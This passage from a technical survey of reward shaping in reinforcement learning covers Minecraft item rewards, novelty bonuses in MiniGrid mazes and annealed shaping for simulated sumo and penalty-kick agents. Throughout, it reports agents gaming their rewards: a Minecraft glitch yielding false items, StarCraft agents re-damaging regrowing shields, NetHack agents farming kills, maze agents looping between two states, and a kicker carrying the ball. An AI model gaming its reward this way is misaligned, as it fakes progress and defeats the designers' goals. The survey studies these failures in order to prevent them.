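To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to make a series of tools. The player turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, then uses these to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. With those the player can mine iron ore, smelt it into ingots and make an iron pickaxe, the first tool that can mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, so a reward for the diamond alone would be extremely sparse.

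The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, gave a reward for each step toward obtaining a diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent receives a reward the first time it completes each subtask. The first reward is 1 and each later one is double the previous one, except the diamond's, which is four times the previous one. The diamond is therefore worth roughly twice as much as all the earlier rewards combined. In the 2021 competition, an episode ended when the agent obtained a diamond, died or reached 18,000 steps, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022).

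This strict rule doesn't reward the agent for collecting the quantities that crafting requires. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entry to the competition, notes that the agent needs several copies of the basic materials to make its tools but earns nothing after the first copy of each.

MineRL also has a dense variant of the task, which gives the reward for every acquisition, including the second log. This may create a bonus loop, depending on what counts as an acquisition. A player can place a crafting table, break it and pick it up again. If each pickup counts, the agent can repeat this for reward until the episode ends.

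OpenAI's VPT agent uses a rule between these two. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, aimed to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. They estimated how many of each item a human player might gather for this and rewarded the agent only up to that number. They divided each item's reward by that number, so 20 planks together earn the same as one crafting table. Items that players reach later earn larger rewards. DreamerV3, a later agent from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, has a simpler scheme. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of twelve milestones in an episode. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which uses the same task, lists these milestones.

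| Item | VPT: reward for each | VPT: number rewarded | DreamerV3: reward for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 | none |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 | none |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 | 1 |
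| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit | none |

A VPT agent that collects every rewarded item, three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe earns 40. The limits on how many of each item earn a reward matter because the task is so long. Baker and colleagues note that human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. At VPT's discount of 0.999, a diamond 10,000 steps away is worth about 0.00012, and a plank collected now is worth 0.05, about 400 times as much. Without a limit on planks, an agent with an iron pickaxe would earn more by going back to the trees than by looking for diamonds. Once the agent reaches the limit, more planks earn nothing, so it has no reason to prefer them to even a distant diamond.

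Baker and colleagues did not limit the rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep mining and crafting after its first success. If the reward counted every pickup, an agent could drop a diamond and collect it again for another reward of 8/3. They describe no such behaviour during training, but the agent found a diamond in fewer than one episode in five, so it had few chances to learn this.

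Even with these limits, the agent can earn reward for items it does not need. It can make a diamond pickaxe without torches, and it can burn wood in the furnace instead of coal. Baker and colleagues rewarded torches and coal because human players find them useful, and together they are worth up to 4 points, as much as the iron pickaxe. The agent rarely placed its torches or smelted with its coal, so most of this reward was for items it did not use.

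The order of the rewards can also mislead the agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table on the surface, but the agent needs that table to make the next item, a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first would avoid this problem, but it takes a few seconds and earns no immediate reward. An agent that hurries to the cobblestone makes the same mistake as the simulated runner that sprints past its turning points.

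### The inventory as a record of past rewards

In Minecraft, an agent's inventory, the list of items it carries, can substitute for a visited flag. MineRL agents receive a 64 by 64 pixel image and the number of each required item they hold. An agent with an empty inventory can infer that the first log will earn a reward.

The inventory is a useful record of progress because making each tool requires the steps before it. An agent that holds a wooden pickaxe must already have obtained a log, planks, sticks and a crafting table, even if none of them remain. The best tool it holds therefore acts like the counter for checkpoints in a fixed order.

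The inventory fails as a record of past rewards when an item disappears and nothing else shows that the agent once had it. If an agent turns its only log into planks and the planks into a crafting table, then places the table and walks away, its inventory is as empty as a new player's, but its next log, plank and table will earn nothing under the MineRL rule. Dropping or destroying a tool has the same effect. Sometimes losing an item is good play. Baker and colleagues report that their agent learned to burn wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. The record is still intact if the agent has a stone pickaxe, which implies that it has already earned the reward for the wooden one.

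It is harder to tell from the inventory whether an agent has reached a quantity limit than whether it has obtained an item before. A VPT agent with two logs may have gathered only those two, in which case six more will earn reward, or it may have gathered eight and used six, in which case more logs will earn nothing. Its tools don't show which happened. VPT agents also have less information than MineRL agents, because they receive only the screen image and have to open a menu to see everything they carry. Their network processes 128 frames at a time, with some information carried over from earlier frames. Those frames cover 6.4 seconds of play in a 10-minute episode.

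DreamerV3 has another way to keep a record of which rewards the agent has already received, using the recurrent state of its world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent learns this model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, including the next reward. The model updates its recurrent state at every step and carries it forward. To predict correctly that a second log will bring no reward, the model has to retain the fact that the first log already brought one, so training it to predict rewards encourages it to keep the record. The policy and the critic both use the recurrent state as input.

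This arrangement could also fail because the policy learns from imagined 16-step sequences generated by the world model. If the model's state no longer records that an item has already earned its reward, the model may predict that reward again, and the policy would then train on a bonus that the real game never gives.

### False items and repeated kills

The best-documented exploit of VPT's reward uses a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book, described by Dharna and colleagues. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the player's inventory without any crafting. The player cannot use it, and the game does not count it as crafted, but VPT's reward function detected it as a new item. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way and then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe.

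Rewarding the table only once limits the gain from this trick to one point, but if the false table uses up that reward, the agent earns nothing for making a real one. It then has to discover a real table's value through the later items that the table makes possible. A once-only bonus therefore depends heavily on correct detection.

It is unclear how much damage the glitch did. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers hypothesized it was the main reason training from the general VPT model failed even at the steps needed for a pickaxe. In the original work, Baker and colleagues report that the same kind of run learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but failed at smelting iron. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Both groups report that a version of the model with extra training on videos of the first minutes of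 play did much better, and Dharna and colleagues add that this version did not fall into the glitch.

There are clear cases of repeated reward in other games. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which regrow over time. Instead of destroying a weakened unit, the agents let its shield recover and then damaged it again. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points without progressing towards the end of the game. Limiting the number of rewarded kills or the amount of rewarded damage would address both problems, but too low a limit would remove the guidance for fights the agent still needs to win.

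### What the agents achieved

Agents in the 2019 MineRL competition had to learn from a limited amount of play, and *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that no team obtained a diamond. Baker and colleagues cite two earlier systems that used simplified controls and obtained one in about 0.1 percent of 15-minute episodes.

VPT used the ordinary mouse and keyboard, which makes the start much harder. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent pressing keys at random has almost no chance of earning the first reward. Baker and colleagues therefore began by training a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the item rewards for about 1.4 million episodes, or 16.8 billion frames, which took six days on 80 GPUs and more than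 56,000 CPUs. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. The corresponding rates for human players given the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

The item rewards alone did not produce this result. An agent that started without the video training earned almost no reward. Another started from the better video-trained model but had no penalty for drifting away from it. It learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get. Baker and colleagues think it lost the skills for later items before it had earned any reward for using them.

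*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) describes training DreamerV3 from scratch, without human data. Each agent trained for 100 million steps over nine days on a single GPU, in episodes of up to 36,000 steps, and every agent found a diamond at least once. None of the competing algorithms did, although several reached the iron pickaxe.

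VPT's 20 percent is a share of episodes, while DreamerV3's result is a share of trained agents, each counted as a success if it found even one diamond in thousands of episodes. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* reports an average return of 9.1 out of a possible 12 for DreamerV3, so a typical episode ended well short of a diamond. DreamerV3 also had easier controls, with a simplified way of breaking blocks, and three times as long as VPT to find a diamond, but it used less than one percent as many frames as VPT's reinforcement learning.

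In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, which learns without playing Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes its training data as 2,500 hours of recorded play by the contractors Baker and colleagues had hired. The agent then practises inside a world model, and its developers call it the first to obtain diamonds using only recorded data. Such an agent cannot find a loop in the real game during training, but it can exploit mistakes in the model. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent trained inside a learned copy of the shooting game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game.

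None of these experiments trains the same agent with both once-only and repeated rewards. The improvement that Nichol and colleagues report without figures concerns the penalty for moving backwards, not whether rewards repeat. VPT and DreamerV3 differ in their rewards, but also in their controls, algorithms, episode lengths and prior training, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of repeating rewards. The case for limiting repeated rewards in these games rests mainly on calculation and on exploits seen elsewhere. A designer could test the effect directly by training an agent on each of MineRL's two variants in the same world and comparing the number of diamonds it finds.

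## Procedurally generated mazes: novelty paid only on the first visit

The item rewards in Minecraft depend on a list that a designer wrote in advance. A novelty bonus needs no list, because it rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. The simplest kind gives a reward of 1/N(s), where N(s) is the lifetime count of the agent's visits to state s, taken over all of its training. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.001 on the thousandth, so in a game with one fixed map the bonus gradually disappears.

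Lifetime novelty bonuses work badly in procedurally generated environments, where a program builds a new map for every episode. MiniGrid, a common test for these methods, is a family of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls. The agent sees a square of 7 by 7 tiles in front of it and receives a base reward only for finishing, which is smaller if it finishes slowly. It rarely meets the same maze twice, so nearly every state in a new maze counts as novel. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports that lifetime novelty usually fails in hard environments of this kind because the agent becomes trapped around newly generated states.

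### How novelty becomes a loop

Suppose an agent opens a door and enters a cell it has never seen. It earns a novelty bonus, and it earns another if it steps out and back in. With an exact lifetime count, the bonus would halve on the second entry. But large environments have too many states to count, so many systems estimate novelty with random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to copy the output of another whose random weights never change. The copying error serves as the novelty estimate because it is large on unfamiliar observations and small on familiar ones. The error shrinks slowly over many updates, so a cell that is novel at the start of an episode still earns almost the full bonus after twenty visits.

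The agent can also earn novelty rewards without going anywhere. In the "noisy TV" problem, a screen that changes at random keeps showing images the agent has not seen or cannot predict, so the agent stays in front of it.

### RIDE: dividing by the visit count

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for actions that change its surroundings. A network turns each state s into a list of numbers e(s), and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

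‖e(s′) − e(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

The numerator is the distance between the two lists. N_ep(s′) is the number of visits to s′ in the current episode, including this one. The network learns e(s) by predicting which action the agent took between two states and what the next list will be, so training does not push it to record things the agent cannot influence. In one seven-room maze, the average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for moving forward.

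The distance does not fade with training. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this an advantage, because the agent still has guidance after 100 million steps, when count-based bonuses have shrunk to almost nothing. But without the denominator, the agent could earn reward indefinitely by looping between two very different states.

The denominator reduces the reward from looping but doesn't remove it, since 1/√n never reaches zero. Episodes in a 12-room maze last at most 240 steps. If every move has a distance of 1, a two-state loop over a full episode earns 240 without the denominator and about 40 with it, before discounting. Visiting a new cell at every step would earn 240. The loop therefore still earns more if its two states are more than about six times as far apart as ordinary neighbours, or if the agent has run out of new cells.

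### BeBold and NovelD: paying for the first visit

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, use a stricter rule. Their bonus is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0), if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

The difference between the two terms is large only when the agent moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. The aim is to reward reaching the boundary of the explored region instead of everything inside it. In practice, the RND error replaces 1/N.

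Zhang, Xu and colleagues published the method again in 2021 as *NovelD*. They multiply the novelty of the state the agent leaves by a factor α and find that 0.5 works best. With that value, a move in either direction between two equally novel states also earns a bonus, so the first-visit rule matters more.

The table shows an agent that starts in cell A, moves to B and then goes back and forth between B and C. The lifetime counts stay fixed at 100 for A, 50 for B and 2 for C during this short sequence. Every move has a RIDE distance of 1.

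| Step | Cell entered | Visit in this episode | RIDE without the count | RIDE | BeBold without the first-visit rule | BeBold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1st | 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | C | 1st | 1 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | B | 2nd | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 2nd | 1 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 3rd | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | C | 3rd | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 4.6 | 1.45 | 0.49 |

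The loop in the BeBold column earns reward because of the "max". Without it, each return from C to B would give −0.48, the six steps would add up to 0.49, and further loops would add nothing. Apart from discounting, the difference of two novelties is potential-based shaping with novelty as the potential. Zhang and colleagues cut off the negative half, which created the same asymmetry that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle round in circles, and the first-visit rule then removes the incentive to loop. They tried keeping the negative half, but the agent did worse.

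### Removing the limit

The loop is clearest in RIDE's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time. On a 12-room maze task, Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained an agent on the distance alone, without dividing by the count. It never visited more than about 10 different states in an episode, while the full method reached about 100. After training, the agent without the count went back and forth between two states, while the full method's agent passed through each state once on its way to the goal.

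The agent without the count still solved the easier tasks, though more slowly, and failed on the hardest. Raileanu and Rocktäschel credit its successes to entropy regularisation, a training term that encourages random actions, which sometimes broke the agent out of the loop for long enough to find the goal. When they removed that term too, the agent either settled on a poor policy or failed completely.

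Zhang and colleagues tested BeBold on 12 MiniGrid tasks, with four runs of 120 million steps each. BeBold solved all 12, RIDE solved six, and plain RND solved two. Zhang and colleagues also tested RND with the first-visit rule, to separate the rule's effect from that of the boundary bonus. The table lists average test scores for four of the tasks, where a score above zero means the agents learned to finish. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and open a locked door.

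| Task | RND | RND with the first-visit rule | RIDE | BeBold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, 7 rooms of size up to 8 | 0 | solved | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MultiRoom, 12 rooms of size up to 10 | 0 | failed | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| KeyCorridor, room size 4 | 0 | solved | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| KeyCorridor, room size 5 | 0 | failed | 0 | 0.94 |

The first-visit rule was enough to solve two tasks that had failed without it, but the two harder tasks also needed the boundary bonus. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that removing the rule from NovelD lowers performance, but they did not say by how much.

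The boundary bonus addresses a slower oscillation that no per-episode rule can prevent. As an RND agent explores a second room, the novelty there falls below that of the first, so the policy turns back, and over training it alternates between the two. On a fixed maze of seven rooms, RND was stuck in the fifth room after 9.8 million steps, while BeBold had explored all seven after 4.6 million.

### Which count does the work

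If the per-episode limit matters so much, the lifetime part of the bonus may be unnecessary. In *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Wang et al. (2023) compared combinations of lifetime and per-episode bonuses on MiniGrid. Per-episode bonuses alone matched or beat the best earlier methods, while agents given only lifetime bonuses made hardly any progress. They attribute this to the lifetime bonus measuring the novelty of states inaccurately.

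In RIDE's ablation, an agent trained only on the per-episode count, with no distance term, solved none of the tasks. But *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) reports that a bonus of β/√N_ep is enough to solve the 7-room and 12-room tasks in the table.

The shaping weight probably explains much of this disagreement. The 2022 experiment searched over four weights and chose 0.005, so the bonuses for a hundred new cells totalled at most 0.5, less than the full reward for finishing. Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept the settings they had chosen for full RIDE, with a weight of 0.5 on these two tasks. That weight multiplies small distances in full RIDE, but in the count-only version it multiplies a number that starts at 1. A hundred new cells would then give a total bonus of 50, and the main effect of finishing would be to stop the agent from collecting more. Different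 amounts of entropy regularisation may also account for part of the gap.

This is the same problem as the corridor's side alley, but the detour is now a complete tour of the maze. Whether the tour is worth more than the exit depends on the bonus's weight. *Go Beyond Imagination* offers one way to shorten the tour. Its record for each episode includes both the states the agent has visited and those a learned model predicts it could reach. The agent earns a bonus when this record grows, so it gains little by walking into a corner the model has already predicted.

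### When no state repeats

Per-episode counts only work if the agent can return to a state and the code recognises it. BeBold's code stores each raw observation in a table and checks whether it has appeared before in the episode. If a room contains a ball that changes at random among MiniGrid's six colours, an agent that stands still in front of it can collect up to six "first visits". Ten such balls have about 60 million colour combinations, so the agent would almost never see the same one twice. N_ep would almost always be 1, so RIDE would divide by 1, BeBold's first-visit test would pass, and neither formula would limit repeated bonuses.

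Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BeBold suffers from the noisy TV problem and suggest this as a reason for its poor results on tasks with randomly moving obstacles. They also expect trouble in robotics, where positions are continuous and no measurement repeats exactly. For the dungeon game NetHack, they avoided the problem by counting only a few hand-picked facts, such as the agent's position and the dungeon level.

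Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE with a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent took a certain action. A method that rewards prediction errors did worse because the ball attracted the agent, and a lifetime count needed more training. They describe RIDE as robust to the distraction. This protection comes from RIDE's learned distance, which training does not push to encode unpredictable changes, rather than from its visit count.

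The 2022 work by Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues, in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, argues that the success of these methods depends critically on the per-episode count, and that they therefore fall short where the state space is vast. Their method, E3B, replaces the exact count with a measure of similarity. It turns each observation into a list of numbers e, much as RIDE does, and gives the bonus

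eᵀC⁻¹e

where C is a matrix that sums up the lists seen so far in the episode, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Take lists of two numbers and a constant of 1. The first observation, (1, 0), earns 1. If it occurs again it earns 1/2, then 1/3, as a count would give. An observation of (0.8, 0.6) after a single visit to (1, 0) earns 0.68, although it has never occurred before, because it resembles something that has. An entirely different observation, (0, 1), still earns 1. Whether this limits a loop depends on the learned list leaving out the random changes.

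### A record the policy cannot see

All these methods keep the visit record in code outside the agent, as with the furthest position in Sonic. Only a policy with memory, such as the recurrent network in RIDE's agent, may be able to tell whether a view has already earned its bonus.

Malegaonkar and colleagues examined memory and bonuses together in August 2026. They trained their five networks with memory, and one without, each under three conditions: no bonus, E3B and NovelD. A separate network calculated the bonus from the current observation alone, so the bonus took no account of what the agent remembered. The policy also received no signal about what had already earned a bonus. On the invisible-path task, with a base reward only for success, the success rates were as follows.

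| Network | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 4% |

The gains differ widely although every network trained with the same bonus, because seeing new tiles on the path doesn't help an agent that forgets them. On a second task, the agent had to notice an object near the start and recall it later at a fork. The bonus lifted GRU and LSTM from chance (50 percent) to between 86 and 98 percent, because the agent only had to remember one fact after finding the object. On a third task, which showed the agent a fixed sequence to repeat, exploring could reveal nothing, and neither bonus made a substantial difference.

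A hidden visit record would produce the fall from 6 to 0 percent for the network without memory, but the fall doesn't prove that the record was the cause, because the task itself also requires memory and no version of the experiment showed the policy the record. The study measured success, not what the networks stored. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did test the effect of showing the agent such a record for E3B. They added its matrix C to the agent's input and reported better exploration than with plain E3B.

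Malegaonkar and colleagues also found that a first-visit bonus interferes less with a good shaping reward than an every-step bonus does. When they added a reward of 0.1 for each step of forward progress along the path, RetNet reached 75 percent without a novelty bonus, 61 percent with E3B, the every-step bonus, and 78 percent with NovelD, the first-visit bonus.

### Distinct states as a potential

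Neither E3B nor NovelD is potential-based, so the 1999 theorem does not protect the best policy from either. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, show how to write a novelty bonus that has a similar guarantee. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. A potential can then depend on this history h, and the shaping reward is

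γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

One example sets Φ(h) to the number of distinct states the agent has visited so far in all of training. With a discount of 0.99 and 50 states visited, a step to a familiar state earns 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.50, and a step to a new one earns 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49. A loop through familiar states earns the same per step as any other route through familiar states. Once the agent has visited every state, all steps earn the same amount.

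Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a reward eventually becomes harmless if Φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit. As in ordinary potential-based shaping, the shaping rewards in an episode telescope, so the policy can influence only the potential at the end. Under these conditions, Φ can make only finitely many jumps larger than any chosen ε. After the last such jump, no policy can gain more than ε from novelty, so the best policy for the shaped reward is within ε of the best for the base reward.

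The test task had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. An agent whose potential was the number of different levers it had tried explored more levers than an agent without a bonus, and still settled on the right one. An agent given a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

The second test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must first back up the opposite slope to build up speed. When rewarded for distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but did not speed up learning. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was the greatest distance reached so far in training, after smoothing. This resembles the furthest point in Sonic, but the record does not reset between episodes, and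 it is used as a potential instead of being rewarded directly.

For the noisy TV problem, Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential equal to the agent's best prediction accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching random images cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the reward for watching eventually stops.

Episodes of different lengths need care because the discount on the final potential depends on when the episode ends. With 50 states visited and none left to find, shaping subtracts 0.50 from the reward at each step, or about 32 after discounting over a 100-step walk to the goal. If the agent could end the episode after one step, a base reward of 10 at the goal would not be enough to keep it going. Mountain Car avoids the problem because only reaching the goal ends an episode early. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, as Grześ recommends, would remove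 the pressure to quit, but it would also cancel the whole bonus. Lidayan and colleagues object to this kind of cancellation because what the agent has learned keeps its value after an episode stops.

The bonuses that work best in MiniGrid do not meet the conditions of the proof. The proof requires a quantity that only rises, but a per-episode count returns to zero at every reset. BeBold relies on a different safeguard: the lifetime part of its bonus shrinks towards zero as the counts grow, leaving only the base reward. Zhang and colleagues criticise bonuses based on changes in representation because they do not shrink in this way. RIDE's bonus does not shrink this way either, though Raileanu and Rocktäschel report that their agent learned to avoid moving obstacles even when chasing them earned large bonuses.

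A lifetime count of distinct states meets the conditions on a fixed map, where the agent eventually runs out of new states. But when every episode brings a new maze, the count keeps rising throughout training, and the bonus may never stop mattering.

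## Simulated wrestlers and penalty takers: annealing the shaping reward to zero

A once-only bonus suits things an agent does at one moment, such as opening a door, but a simulated humanoid has to stay upright at every timestep. Designers usually teach it to stand with a small reward for each timestep it stays on its feet, which it can collect for as long as the episode lasts. Annealing leaves this reward repeatable but lowers its shaping weight to zero partway through training.

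Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used annealing to train simulated bodies for four one-against-one games. The bodies were a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. The agents learned with PPO and practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In the table, the base reward comes only at the end of a match and the shaping reward comes at every step.

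| Game | Base reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal: each agent runs to the far side | 1,000 for arriving first, −1,000 for the other; −1,000 each if neither arrives | Forward speed, standing bonus, minus distance to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass: one runs, one blocks | Runner: 1,000 for arriving, otherwise −1,000. Blocker: 1,000 for a block if still standing, 0 if fallen, −1,000 if the runner arrives | Runner: as above. Blocker: standing bonus, plus the runner's distance from the goal |
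| Sumo: knock the opponent down or out of the ring | 1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a loss, −1,000 each for a draw | Standing bonus, minus distance from the ring's centre |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty shootout | 1,000 for a goal or a save, −1,000 for the other; a successful defender also gets 500 for touching the ball and 500 for still standing | Kicker: forward speed, standing bonus, minus distance to the ball, minus the ball's distance from the goal. Defender: standing bonus, plus the ball's distance from the goal |

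Every shaping reward also subtracts small penalties for motor effort and hard impacts. The humanoid's standing bonus is 5 per step while the centre of its body is at least 1 unit high, and −5 otherwise. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* explains that the researchers adapted the sumo reward from an existing reward for teaching a humanoid to walk, removing the term for speed and adding the distance from the centre. They didn't tune the weights, and no term explicitly rewards tackling, ducking or feinting, all of which the agents eventually learned.

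The agents could not have started learning without the shaping reward, because an untrained humanoid falls over and a kicker moving at random almost never gets the ball past a defender.

### The annealing rule

At step t of a match that ends at step T, the agent receives

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R

Here s_t is the shaping reward, R is the base reward for the result, and [t = T] equals 1 on the last step and 0 before it. The shaping weight α starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. Each iteration uses 409,600 steps, so the shorter schedule lasts about 205 million steps. In a typical run, the shaping reward was present for 10 to 15 percent of training.

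Suppose a sumo humanoid stands 2 units from the centre and loses 0.3 to movement costs. Its shaping reward is 5 − 2 − 0.3 = 2.7. If it had fallen in the same place, the shaping reward would be −5 − 2 − 0.3 = −7.3.

| α | Iteration | Ordinary step, standing | Last step, after a win | Last step, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.35 | 501.35 | −503.65 |
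| 0 | 500 onwards | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

At the start of training, winning earns no more than standing still for one more step. It also ends the match, so the agent stops collecting standing bonuses. Suppose a match lasts at most 500 steps. The agent can stand until time runs out, or it can attack and settle the match on step 100.

At Bansal and colleagues' discount of 0.995, standing for 500 steps earns 496 in shaping reward, while standing for 100 steps earns 213. A win on step 100 is worth 609, a loss on step 100 is worth −609, and a draw on step 500 is worth −82. When α is 1, standing always earns more than attacking. At 0.5, the agent has to win more than about 67 percent of its attacks to do better than standing. At 0, it needs to win only about 43 percent, because a draw carries the same penalty as a defeat, only later. An attack with even odds becomes worthwhile once α drops below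 about 0.22, near iteration 390.

### Agents that kept the shaping reward

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without annealing, giving them the full shaping reward plus the base reward throughout training. This is equivalent to freezing the annealed reward at α = 0.5, because halving every reward does not change the best policy. In the example above, such an agent would attack only if it expected to win two times in three.

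The researchers then matched the two kinds of agent against each other at intervals during training and averaged the results over 800 games. They ran the comparison once in Sumo and twice in Kick and Defend, first with an annealed kicker and then with an annealed defender. The annealed agents won "by a margin", in the researchers' words, and needed less experience to learn.

The agents trained with permanent shaping had learned to collect particular parts of the shaping reward. In Sumo, they stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the defender learned to stand but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with annealed shaping easily stopped it.

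The kicker's behaviour follows from its reward. When it stands directly behind the ball, its distance to the ball plus the ball's distance to the goal equals the kicker's distance to the goal. Kicking the ball 5 units ahead moves it 5 units closer to the goal but 5 units farther from the kicker, so the kick itself earns nothing. Walking forward with the ball shortens the total at every step and also earns the forward-speed bonus.

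The humanoids kept standing after the standing bonus was annealed to zero, because falling over loses a sumo match. Bansal and colleagues tested this skill by pushing a sumo humanoid with simulated gusts of wind for up to 500 steps. Under the weakest gusts it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. Under the strongest, it lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. *Competitive Self Play* claims that the walkers "would fall over immediately", which overstates the gap. The walkers had also never trained against an opponent, so the test does not isolate the effect of annealing.

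### What the comparison leaves open

Bansal and colleagues' unannealed agents received the shaping reward throughout training. The experiment shows that permanent shaping, at this weight, produces worse fighters than temporary shaping. It does not show whether an agent that has already learned to stand in the centre would start to fight once the reward disappeared. The annealed agents may never have learned to stand there, since their shaping weight fell from the first iteration.

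Weak practice opponents may also explain some of the later defeats of agents with permanent shaping. These agents presumably practised against older versions of agents with the same reward, which mostly stood still, so they would have had little reason to learn how to resist a tackle.

The comparison also includes only full weight and annealing, with no tuning of the shaping weight. A designer might have fixed much of the problem by shrinking the shaping reward without annealing it. In the sumo example, a permanent shaping weight below about 0.29 would make an attack with even odds better than standing.

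Later experiments also showed that a strong shaping reward can do harm late in training. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) reports tests on a simulated pushing task with a shaping reward derived from a learned graph of states. Keeping the reward's weight high to the end gave worse results than lowering it late in training. Applying the full weight from the start also slowed learning, apparently because the graph was still unreliable.

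*AtomicRL* (2026) describes robot manipulation experiments that anneal even a potential-based reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A neural network may still fail to find that policy, and the researchers argue that persistent shaping can dilute the final success signal and draw training towards local gains.

More recently, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared permanent shaping with competition in drone racing. One drone trained alone with a reward for getting closer to the next gate. Others trained against an opponent, with rewards for passing gates and finishing laps first. In simulated races on two tracks without obstacles, the competitively trained drone beat the one trained alone in 50 of 50 races on one track and 42 of 50 on the other.

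Flying alone with obstacles, the drone trained on the progress reward never completed a three-lap run on either track. The obstacles forced drones to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The progress reward therefore has the same problem as Sonic's signed reward at a dead end.

But Pasumarti and colleagues also found that progress rewards were more reliable for a drone training alone on a clear track. Its laps averaged 4.76 seconds with progress rewards, against 5.29 with only sparse rewards. The competitive reward still uses gates as milestones, giving a drone 10 for each gate it passes in the lead and 5 for each gate it passes while behind. The experiment didn't include an annealed version of the progress reward, so it can't show whether fading would have worked as well.

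### Removing the reward by clock or by trigger

Bansal and colleagues removed their shaping reward on a fixed schedule that reached zero after 500 iterations, regardless of what the agent had learned. A designer can instead use a trigger, which removes the reward when some measure of performance reaches a threshold.

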